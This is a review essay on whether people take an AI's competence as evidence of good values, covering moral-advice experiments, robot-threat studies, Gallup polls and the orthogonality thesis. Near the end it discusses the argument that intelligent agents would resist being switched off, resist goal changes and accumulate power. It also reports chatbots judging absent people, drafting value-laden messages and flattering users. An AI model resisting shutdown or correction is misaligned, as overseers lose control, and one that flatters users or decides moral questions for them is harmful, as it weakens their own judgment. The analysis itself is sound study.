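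## Whether perceived competence wins acceptance for moral advice

If people think better of a system's values because it is competent, they should also be more willing to adopt its moral judgments, although someone can trust a system and still reject its judgment on a moral question. Researchers can test this willingness without asking about trust, by recording people's moral judgments before and after they read the system's advice.

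### Two ways to change one's mind

Suppose a woman has promised to drive her sister to the airport on Saturday, and a friend then offers her a concert ticket for the same afternoon. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it advises her to keep the promise because her sister has no time to arrange another lift. If she hadn't considered this and now sees that it matters, the reason has persuaded her, and it would be just as good coming from any other source. She is deferring to the chatbot if she drives to the airport only because it recommended doing so.

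A system's competence matters mainly when people defer to it, because a recommendation given without reasons is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever gives it. People can also defer partially, which Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) describe in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* as giving weight to the adviser's word alongside other evidence.

Many philosophers object to deferring to others about morality, though deferring to a physicist about physics seems sensible. They argue that someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her so does not understand why it is wrong, and gets no practice at judging for herself. Writers who care more about outcomes answer that people should leave moral decisions to whoever makes them best. Landes and colleagues agree with the objectors, and think it especially unwise to defer to a large language model (LLM)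 because it produces text from statistical patterns with no commitment to truth. Their objection does not rule out learning from the reasons an LLM gives, which readers can assess for themselves.

### The same advice from a philosopher and a chatbot

In Study 1, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in the United Kingdom six everyday dilemmas between self-interest and the interests of others. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice for each side. Each participant read either altruistic or egoistic advice, supposedly from ChatGPT or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

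People who read egoistic advice from ChatGPT or a philosopher gave more egoistic answers, by about 13 points with one adviser and 15 with the other. The difference between the advisers could easily be due to chance, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy.

Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so one could have been much more persuasive than the other. The study also compares a human with a machine, and the two differ in much more than competence.

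People's opinion of the adviser depended far more on its verdict than on its identity. Participants rated altruistic advisers at 73.0 for reliability and egoistic ones at 34.7. This is not a case of merging competence with values, because participants had learned something about what the adviser recommends.

### A good record and a bad one

Study 2 comes closest to a behavioural test of merging, because it varied how capable a system seemed while keeping its final moral advice the same. The 490 participants first gave their views on either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with five other dilemmas. They then helped "test" a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. For about half of them, it was instructed to give very useful advice, and for the rest, to give advice that looked useful but wasn't.

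Each participant asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and then read its advice on one of the earlier dilemmas. The good and poor versions clearly differed in quality. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the poor version recommended choosing a project anthem, holding daily interpretive dance sessions and keeping three varieties of potted plant. After the first two answers, participants rated the good version's advice at 38.0 and the poor version's at −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50.

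Everyone then saw their original dilemma again, with advice that appeared to come from AdviceAI but was really one of the passages from Study 1. The table shows the average change in their answers, calculated from the published statistical model. Positive numbers are moves towards the altruistic option.

| AdviceAI's record | After altruistic advice | After egoistic advice | Gap between the two |
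|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 |
| Poor | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 |

People moved towards whichever option AdviceAI recommended, and a good record did not make them move further. The gap was 5.3 points smaller after a good record, but this difference could be due to chance. Yet participants who had encountered the version with a good record rated it more trustworthy and said they were more willing to follow its advice.

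Landes and colleagues conclude that neither past performance nor judged trustworthiness affected persuasion. Their evidence about trustworthiness is indirect, because it comes from the finding that a good record raised trust but not persuasion. They do not report in the main text whether the participants who trusted AdviceAI most were also persuaded most. Participants also rated trustworthiness with a single question, which does not separate performance trust from moral trust.

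The result rules out a large effect of past performance but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap about 15 points smaller after a good record to one about 5 points larger. Participants' final ratings of AdviceAI's quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, were 80.5 for the good version and 50.6 for the poor one. If persuasion had been proportional to these ratings, the good version would have been about 1.6 times as persuasive and its gap about 12 points larger, which is outside that interval.

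An effect a quarter of that size would be 3 points, well inside the interval. A quarter is a reasonable guess for merging, because in the OmegaAI experiments perceived morality rose by roughly a quarter of a point for every point of perceived intelligence. The same design would need about 11,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

Participants may also have partly discounted the poor record by the time it was supposed to matter. Their average rating of the poor version rose from −33.4 to 0.6 after they read the sensible passage about the laptop or the car. Some may have decided that AdviceAI was better at this kind of question, or that its earlier answers had been a glitch. Study 2 therefore shows that people will accept reasonable-looking moral advice from a system that has just given absurd answers, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would accept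 worse advice from a system that had just given brilliant ones.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

The advice in Study 2 came with reasons, which might have persuaded people regardless of what they thought of AdviceAI. Study 3 therefore varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and received egoistic advice on their test dilemma. One group read the original passage. Another read a bare recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The third read that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

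The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards the egoistic option, while the absurd reasons backfired and moved them 6.9 points towards the altruistic one. The original passage was not reliably more persuasive than the bare recommendation, so Landes and colleagues infer that people were deferring. On their account, people check whether advice "seems good enough" and accept it unless something is obviously wrong.

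This inference is weaker than it first appears. The published averages imply that the original passage moved answers by about 9.9 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation did. A rough calculation from the same figures puts the true difference between −1 and 7 points, so good reasons might have added nothing or doubled the effect. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the movement after the bare recommendation could have come from thinking about the dilemma again.

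A larger experiment supports the same conclusion as Study 3. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) found that 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without, whether it supposedly came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. The paper suggests that advice of any kind offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people may accept a chatbot's verdict mainly because it lets them stop deliberating, without having any particular opinion of the chatbot.

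Neither of Landes and colleagues' chatbot experiments tested whether people accept unexplained advice from a chatbot with a poor record. Study 2 varied AdviceAI's record but always gave reasons for its final advice, while Study 3 varied the reasons but always gave AdviceAI a good record. Competence should matter most when advice comes without reasons, because people then have little except their opinion of the source to judge it by. The participants who accepted unexplained advice in Study 3 had just seen AdviceAI give useful answers. They might have ignored the same advice from the version with the poor record, which suggested potted plants. An experiment that varied both the record and the reasons could test this.

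Asking participants why they changed their minds would not settle whether perceived competence won them over. Most participants in Study 3 said that AdviceAI had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation alone was a reason to change. They also reported rethinking more when given good reasons than when given none, but the good reasons did not reliably move their answers further. Like Nisbett and Wilson's students, they seem to have had little insight into what had influenced them.

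### Distrust does not stop people from listening

People are generally wary of moral advice from AI. Myers and Everett ran four pre-registered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025). In the first two, participants read advice on life-and-death dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. Participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave the same advice, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following the AI's advice.

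Participants trusted advisers much more when they agreed with them, but even then they expected more future disagreement with an AI than with a human. They apparently attributed an AI's good verdict partly to luck. People who assumed that a sophisticated AI must have sound values would not respond this way, although the studies never varied how capable the AI was.

Participants also expected AI to give utilitarian advice, meaning advice based on an action's overall consequences, which may recommend killing one person to save several. In the last study, 377 people compared four advisers, and 48.5% picked the one who always recommended the sacrifice as the most likely to be an AI. Participants overall put the most trust in the one who always rejected it. In an earlier version with 189 people and no consistently utilitarian adviser, participants instead thought the most erratic adviser was the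 most likely to be an AI.

Some of the distrust of utilitarian advisers came from disagreement with their advice. When Myers and Everett accounted for participants' own views, the distrust disappeared in dilemmas about whether to help many strangers or someone close, but remained when the advice was to kill someone. In those cases it was somewhat weaker for AI advisers than for human ones, perhaps because people expected a machine to give utilitarian advice.

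Participants in all four studies gave their own judgement of each dilemma only once, so the studies cannot show whether the advice changed their minds. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises research with 6,896 participants in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI. They still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it followed moral rules rather than utilitarian principles.

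People sometimes explicitly distinguish a machine's knowledge from its morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. One participant thought the robot probably had "decent informational backing" but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Another called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Both considered the robot competent without inferring anything about its values. But Landes and colleagues' results suggest that such people might still shift their judgments towards the machine's advice.

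### Sounding competent

A chatbot's manner can also make it seem competent. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young and well educated. Participants spent about six minutes discussing personal stress with a chatbot that was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or formal, logical and efficient. They then read a dilemma, which in some cases involved a risk of death, and the chatbot's scripted verdict on it, which was either utilitarian or a refusal to cause harm.

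The chatbot's style alone had little effect on whether participants thought it capable of moral choice or moral emotion. How well the style suited the situation mattered more. When no lives were at risk, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy. In life-or-death cases, they saw the competent-sounding one as more capable of both moral choice and moral emotion, particularly when it gave a utilitarian verdict.

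That last result looks a little like merging, since a businesslike manner is no evidence of concern for others, but people may also have taken sober language as a sign that the chatbot took the matter seriously, much as patients expect a surgeon not to joke about a risky operation. The experiment also set competence against warmth, so the competent-sounding chatbot may have been rated higher because the other one sounded cheerful about death. And participants rated the chatbot's moral qualities, which is not the same as agreeing with its verdict.

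### High marks for the advice itself

People are wary of AI advisers, but they often think highly of the advice when they read it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) review some earlier results in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) found that people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduate philosophy students on several qualities, including intelligence and trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of humans. GPT-4o's advice was also rated above advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

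Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from the same column in Appiah's style. In a 2023 pilot study, 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They found GPT-4's answers about as useful as Appiah's. When they had to choose between the two answers to a dilemma, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

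The main study had 642 participants. Those who saw only the dilemmas said they would prefer advice from an AI such as ChatGPT to advice from a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Others read both pieces of advice with the sources named, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. When the sources were hidden, the figure was 53.7%.

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may reflect a change in the question, rather than people losing their distrust once they saw how good the advice was. People who had not seen the advice said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Someone can find a stranger's letter more useful than a friend's and still prefer to ask the friend. The comparison between named and hidden sources is cleaner. Knowing that the advice came from an AI lowered the share of people who favored it by about 7 percentage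 points.

These ratings are evidence about the texts. When the source is hidden, readers cannot be rating the advice higher because they think an AI is competent, since they don't know that an AI wrote it. Even when they do know, the advice is evidence of how well the system handles moral questions. A reader who concludes from several wise answers that a system has moral competence has relevant evidence. She would be merging competence with good values if she expected wise answers because the system was good at chess.

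High ratings are weaker evidence of moral motivation, since a system could write considerate advice without caring about anyone. They may not even show that the advice is especially wise. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Most readers will agree with advice close to what most people already believe, and they may rate it highly for that reason.

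Other studies of labels have mixed results, though they are not specifically about morality. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated advice written by ChatGPT as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another person had written it. They were also less inclined to recommend following it. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants judged recommendations on social and personal problems. They thought AI was a less competent author, but this evidently did not lower their opinion of the advice. A high opinion of a system's competence may therefore not make people more receptive to its advice either.

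### Moral advice in real conversations

In all these experiments, the dilemmas belonged to someone else and nothing depended on the answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an assistant in their own lives. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might be weakening people's ability to judge and act for themselves. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were considerably more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. Such cases also became more common over time.

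Two of the patterns involve moral advice. In some conversations, Claude gave definitive moral judgements about people who were not present, as the programmer's chatbot would have done if it had called her colleague a thief after hearing only her side. In others, it wrote complete personal messages on matters involving the user's values, and users appeared to send them word for word.

A user who sends such a message unchanged may be deferring to Claude, or may have read every line and agreed with it. The conversations also don't show whether users relied on Claude because they thought it was clever, because it was convenient, or because it took their side. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, but any of these reasons could explain that. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that told them they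 were right, which makes the last reason plausible.

It is also unclear how often people treat a chatbot as a moral authority. Landes and colleagues think people are relatively unlikely to ask AI for moral advice, given how averse people say they are to it. But a user may not think of her question as moral. The programmer, for example, might say she only asked for help with an awkward situation at work.

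Researchers could look for merging more directly in conversation records. They could compare users who ask for personal advice just after the chatbot has solved a technical problem with users who ask just after it has failed at one, and see which group more often adopts its wording or verdict. The two groups would differ in other ways, since people with harder technical problems see more failures. A company could control for this by randomly assigning users to a stronger or weaker model for the technical task and giving everyone the same model for the personal question.

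## When greater capability lowers approval

In some experiments, people felt threatened when a machine became more capable. Americans are also about as likely to call AI harmful now as they were in 2023, although it has improved enormously. If people simply took ability as a sign of good values, these improvements should have raised their approval. The findings count against that idea if people disapprove because they think the machine's values are bad, but not if they fear what it could do to them whatever its values are.

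Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish threats to people's jobs, resources or safety (realistic threats) from threats to what makes their group distinctive (identity threats). A capable machine could pose a realistic threat by taking over people's work or doing more damage than a clumsy one could, and an identity threat by doing things that people had thought only humans could do.

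None of this requires a low opinion of the machine's values. An accountant may believe that a new program is honest and careful, and fear for her job for that very reason. People can also fear a machine more while thinking better of its intentions, as Myers and Everett suggested to explain their mixed danger ratings. A simple model is:

perceived danger = perceived chance that it will try to do harm × harm it could do

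People can take greater capability as a sign of good values and still fear the system more. Suppose someone thinks a weak system has a 10% chance of trying to do harm and could do 2 units of damage. The perceived danger is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. She then learns that the system has become far more capable. She takes this as a sign of good values and lowers the chance to 5%, but she thinks the system could now do 8 units of damage. The perceived danger doubles to 0.05 × 8 = 0.4.

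### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with one of two robots. Geminoid HI-2 is an android with hair, skin and clothing, built to look like its human engineer. NAO has a human shape but is easy to tell apart from a person. In some versions, the robot and a narrator claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the others, they said only that the robots could do these things.

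Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened people (on seven-point scales) and their own support for robotics research (on a ten-point scale). The table gives the average ratings, first without the claim that robots outperform humans and then with it.

| Robot in the film | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 4.33 to 4.88: rose | 3.87 to 4.56: rose | 5.94 to 5.12: fell |
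| NAO | 4.49 to 4.25: no clear change | 3.74 to 3.65: no clear change | 5.21 to 5.85: no clear change |

The claim made people feel more threatened and less willing to support research only if they had seen the android. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected it to have these effects whichever robot people saw. Averaged over the two robots, the claim raised realistic threat by only about 0.16 points and identity threat by 0.30, and it hardly changed support for research.

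Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may see a less humanlike robot as a useful machine under human control, even if it outperforms people. They concede that the two robots may have differed in other ways, such as how friendly or repulsive they seemed. The result may not apply to chatbots, which have no body, although one that writes like a person might threaten people's sense of what is distinctively human.

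The ratings are weak evidence about values. People can agree that robots are taking human jobs without thinking the robots are selfish or cruel, and even a robot that threatens human safety may only be careless. Everyone in the study also heard that the robots could play tennis and solve problems, so it compared capable robots with even more capable ones. It is therefore better evidence about machines that surpass people than about competence in general.

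### Robots that can refuse an order

People may worry more about losing control of a robot than about its skill. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks, described either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow them. People who saw the autonomous robots thought robots in general posed a greater threat, both to human safety, jobs and resources (realistic threats) and to human identity (identity threats). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Perceived threats statistically accounted for some of this opposition, and realistic threats often mattered more.

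A robot that can refuse an order has more power than one that can't, because it can act against its owner's wishes, but it isn't necessarily more skilful. Its goals also matter more, because it may follow them instead of its instructions. The experiment doesn't show whether people thought the autonomous robots had worse goals or were only less sure what the robots would do. Its relevance to AI depends on whether people assume that a more intelligent system is harder to control. If they do, greater competence could make them more hostile to a system even if it slightly improved their opinion of its values.

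Greater autonomy does not always turn people against a robot. In *Robocalypse?*, an experiment with 163 German university students, participants read about a robot called VIVA that had either high or low autonomy. They did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings about the more autonomous version. They felt more torn about it, but that difference was no longer significant after a statistical adjustment.

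Some abilities also make people uneasy without obviously threatening their jobs. In two experiments in Grundke's doctoral dissertation, with 335 and 536 participants, people found mind-reading robots eerie. They were less averse to robots that could read emotions, something people do every day. Either skill could make a robot more considerate. Participants may have disliked mind-reading because it exceeds what humans can do, or because they wanted to keep their thoughts private.

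PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* describes research in which exposure to highly capable robots reduced people's sense of personal mastery. People who feel less in control of their lives as a result may oppose robots without having formed any view of the robots' character.

### People with superhuman minds

The same discomfort might arise when a human becomes much more capable. In *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022) ran six experiments in which participants read short stories about people with brain implants. The implants improved memory in most of the experiments, and general intelligence or emotional stability in parts of another. Participants generally approved of implants that treated an ailment or even raised someone to the best human level, but they were more opposed to implants that took people beyond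 that level.

So people objected to ability beyond the human range, rather than to every increase in ability, much as the android worried viewers only when it could outperform humans. Koverola and colleagues measured overall approval of the implants, how fair they seemed, and how far participants dehumanised the people who had them. These judgements are related to morality, but they do not show that participants thought an enhanced person had worse values. Someone can think it unfair for a candidate to sit an exam with a superhuman memory without thinking that she is dishonest or unkind.

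One proposed explanation is that people dislike enhancement because it seems unnatural. Some experts share this reaction. In *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, 43% of researchers had ethical reservations about enhancement that would remain even if its risks were minimised. One researcher called enhancement "unnatural" and compared it to having too many plastic surgeries.

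Fairness explains Koverola and colleagues' results more easily than naturalness does, because restoring a lost ability removes a disadvantage, while a superhuman ability creates an advantage over everyone else. An implant that restores a failing memory is as artificial as one that creates a superhuman memory, so naturalness could explain the results only if people thought that artificial means are acceptable for treating an illness, or that going beyond human limits is itself unnatural.

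This explanation also has difficulty accounting for Tom, the man in Myers and Everett's studies. He became superintelligent by unnatural means, taking a pill, yet people thought slightly better of his morality afterwards. But the two sets of studies asked different questions. Participants might expect Tom to be kinder after taking the pill and still think that nobody should be allowed to take it.

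*Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)* offers a further explanation, that people condemn brain implants and mind uploading because of mechanisms connected with sexual disgust. Koverola and colleagues found that people who were more sensitive to sexual disgust condemned implants more, as did those who put more weight on "binding" moral values such as loyalty, authority and purity. People familiar with science fiction were more approving. These are correlations between participants' dispositions and their attitudes, so they help explain who objects to implants but not why the level of enhancement matters.

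If the opposition comes mainly from concerns about naturalness or from bodily disgust, it probably has little bearing on AI. A chatbot is entirely artificial both before and after an upgrade, and people can use it without having it implanted. Concerns about unfair advantage could apply to AI more easily, for instance if a rich company had the only superhuman system.

### Effective weapons

Autonomous weapons come closer to a case in which people think a capable machine is immoral. Everett and colleagues point out that such weapons, with better sensors, could be more efficient than humans on the battlefield. A 2022 experimental study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found evidence that people still disapprove of them, largely on moral grounds.

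The finding shows that people can strongly disapprove of a machine on moral grounds even in a field where it might perform very well. But it doesn't show that good performance causes the disapproval. Autonomous weapons differ from soldiers in many ways besides efficiency, and someone who objects to any machine choosing whom to kill wouldn't find a less efficient weapon more acceptable.

Researchers could test whether capability makes an autonomous weapon seem less moral by asking people to rate two versions that differ only in how well they work. If the versions differed in accuracy, the more accurate one might also kill fewer bystanders, which would give people a good reason to rate it as more moral. A difference in range or speed would avoid this problem, although people might reasonably fear the more capable weapon more.

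### American opinion since 2023

Polls track opinion as real machines improve, unlike experiments, which vary a machine's ability in a story. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, but Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports almost no overall change in the share of American adults who think AI does more harm than good. It was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. If capability alone drove opinion, the share should have kept rising or kept falling.

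The share of adults under 30 with a negative view of AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults were less negative than the country as a whole in 2023, when the national share was 40%, and more negative in 2026, when it was 39%. Older adults must therefore have become less negative, although both groups saw the same technology improve. If about a fifth of adults are under 30, the share among older adults fell from about 42.5% ((40 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.8) to 37% ((39 − 0.2 × 47) / 0.8).

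Young adults may have seen more of that improvement or have more to lose from it. Other attitudes changed over the same period, as the next table shows.

| Share of Americans who | All adults, 2025 to 2026 | Under 30, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| think AI does more harm than good | 31% to 39% | 36% to 47% |
| trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 31% to 27% | 30% to 20% |
| expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 73% to 79% | 62% to 75% |

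A young woman who can't find her first job may decide that AI does more harm than good because employers are using it to replace people like her. She is judging AI's effects, and perhaps the companies, but she may not think the AI itself has bad values. News of an accident or a scandal could also change the poll's results in any year. The poll can't separate these influences from a reaction to capability. Greater capability may cause some of them, since AI has to be good at a job before an employer can use it to replace anyone.

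The poll also asked how well Americans think AI performs, which matters more for merging than how well it really performs. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of this change was towards thinking AI does these things about as well as people, and Americans still thought on balance that people did them better. Perceived ability therefore rose much less than actual ability. If merging is no stronger than in the OmegaAI experiments, we would not expect such a modest rise to outweigh growing fears about work.

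### From search engine to friend

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) studied the metaphors people use for AI and tracked perceived warmth and competence separately. It asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected 11,790 usable answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Common answers compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine, while 0.5% compared it to a thief.

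The researchers scored the answers using a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the lists for words associated with warmth and subtracted the average for words associated with coldness, which gave a direction from cold to warm. An answer's warmth score, between −1 and 1, measured how closely its list pointed in that direction. They scored competence in the same way.

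Over the period, average perceived warmth rose by 41% and average perceived competence fell by 8%, even though AI systems were improving. People seem to have come to see AI as warmer without seeing it as more able, which is not what one might expect if they merge the two judgments. The rise in warmth fits Gallup's finding that attitudes improved for two years before 2026.

The fall in perceived competence may partly reflect the scoring. People increasingly compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The method gives "search engine" a high score for competence and "friend" a middling one, but someone who switches from "search engine" to "friend" may have started asking AI for advice as well as facts, without losing faith in its ability. The method also misclassified some answers, scoring "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary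 friend" as cold. Such errors may cancel out over thousands of answers, but they make small changes hard to interpret.

The percentages may also make the changes look larger than they are. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral, a rise from 0.050 to 0.0705 is a 41% increase but covers only about 1% of the scale. The warmth score includes friendliness, so a warmer metaphor does not always reflect a better opinion of AI's values.

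### What an average can hide

Approval of AI could fall clearly even if people who admire AI take its competence as a sign that its values are good. Suppose a new model makes everyone think AI is more capable. Four in ten people are impressed and raise their rating of its values by 0.25 points. The other six in ten think about what it could do to them or their jobs and lower their rating by 0.5 points. The average changes by 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.2 points, so a poll would show a fall in approval even though 40% of people had taken AI's ability as a sign of good values.

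A pollster could also make the reverse mistake, since approval could rise after an impressive release only because people find the new model useful. To avoid both mistakes, the pollster would need to question the same people before and after the release, and ask separately about the model's capability, its values, their trust in the company that made it, and whether they expect to lose their jobs to it.

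## Whether intelligence is evidence of good values

Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent AI to care more about others. That expectation was mistaken only if intelligence is poor evidence of good values.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a superintelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

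Bostrom understands intelligence roughly as skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. This skill is useful for almost any goal, good or bad.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes those goals, along with goals so complicated that an agent would need, say, twenty years to check what its goal was, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any remaining goal.

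Armstrong supports this claim by listing what someone who denies it must believe. If she thinks that no highly intelligent agent could have counting sand as its final goal, she must also think that a human society would fail to design such an agent even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed. She must also believe that no pattern of rewards could train one and that no environment could cause one to evolve. Few people would accept all this about counting sand, and human history gives little reason to accept it about cruel goals either.

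Armstrong is more cautious about agents that people could build. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for them but do not prove it.

### Possible agents and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, so intelligence and good values could still be correlated among the agents that do exist. Similarly, a person of almost any height could in principle be a jockey, but if a stranger is two metres tall, that is good evidence that he isn't one.

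If intelligence and good values are positively correlated in practice, an AI's intelligence provides some information about its goals. Myers and Everett correctly say that the thesis is compatible with such a correlation, so they go too far when they write that, given the thesis, an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals.

Armstrong lists famous scientists to suggest that intelligence and ethics vary separately in humans. Darwin was very humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological warfare programme during the Second World War. These examples show that a brilliant person can be cruel, but a hand-picked list cannot show whether brilliant people are cruel more or less often than other people.

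Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals, so they need to work carefully to instil the goals they want. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he said he was targeting the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality by itself. He wanted people who hold this view to argue for it rather than assume it.

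Intelligence may also be evidence of less welcome behaviour. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and preventing others from changing their final goals. Armstrong adds accumulating power to this list. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that these steps would help it. So someone who knew only that an agent was highly intelligent would have some reason to expect it to resist being switched off, whether its final goal was to cure disease or to count sand.

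### Virtue as knowledge

The idea that intelligence leads to goodness is much older than AI. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Everyone wants what is good for them, so a person who chooses the worse of two options must have misjudged them. He says near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do. Someone who could measure good and bad accurately would always choose the better option, so virtue is a kind of knowledge. If Socrates is right, an agent that is better at acquiring knowledge should also be better at acquiring virtue.

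The usual objection is that people often do what they know to be worse. A lung specialist can know exactly what cigarettes are doing to her lungs and still light another one. It is hard to believe, as Socrates would, that she misjudges the harm at that moment.

A machine might be free of such weakness, so another objection matters more for AI. Socrates' argument is about what is good for the agent who chooses. It leads to concern for others only if wrongdoing is always bad for the wrongdoer, a claim Plato defends at length in other dialogues. A machine that wanted only to count sand could drive people off their beaches to do it without misjudging what served its goal.

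### Reason and consistency

Immanuel Kant thought that moral requirements come from reason. He held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made false promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could no longer get a loan this way. He cannot consistently will that everyone follow his principle, so acting on it is contrary to reason. If Kant is right, a more rational agent might also be more moral.

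But the man may understand all this and still make an exception for himself. Kant would call him irrational, even if he chose his lender well and planned his escape perfectly. Kant separated skill in choosing means from the reason that issues moral commands. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this skill, so an agent could be very intelligent in his sense without being rational in Kant's fuller sense.

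Bostrom makes the same point with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight discomfort on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be extremely good at predicting and planning.

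Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from consistency in another way. He argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue its goals, and so must claim a right to them. Because it bases this claim only on being an agent, it must grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong cites Kornai, who proposes Gewirth's argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI.

Critics question the step from needing something to having a right to it. The sand-counting machine needs to be left alone to do its work, but it could want this without believing that anyone ought to leave it alone. If it never claims a right for itself, it does not contradict itself by ignoring everyone else's needs.

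### Moral truths that motivate

A third argument starts from the view that morality consists of facts. It has three premises:

- There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
- Intelligence helps an agent to discover them.
- An agent that recognises a moral truth is motivated to act on it.

If all three are true, more intelligent agents should tend to behave better.

Many philosophers deny that objective moral truths exist, partly because thoughtful people have disagreed about morality for so long. If they are right, a very intelligent machine could still learn what people value, but it would not discover anything that showed its own goals to be wrong.

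The premise that an intelligent agent will discover moral truths is doubtful even if such truths exist. Discovering them may require more than prediction and planning. For example, someone who has never suffered might not be able to fully understand why suffering is bad. An agent also has to look for moral truths, and a machine whose only goal involves sand has little reason to study moral philosophy.

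People who know what is right and do not care are a familiar objection to the premise about motivation. A swindler may agree that it is wrong to cheat pensioners, explain why as well as a philosopher could, and cheat them anyway. David Hume's theory of motivation would explain this. He held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so the swindler can have all the right beliefs about pensioners and have no desire to spare them.

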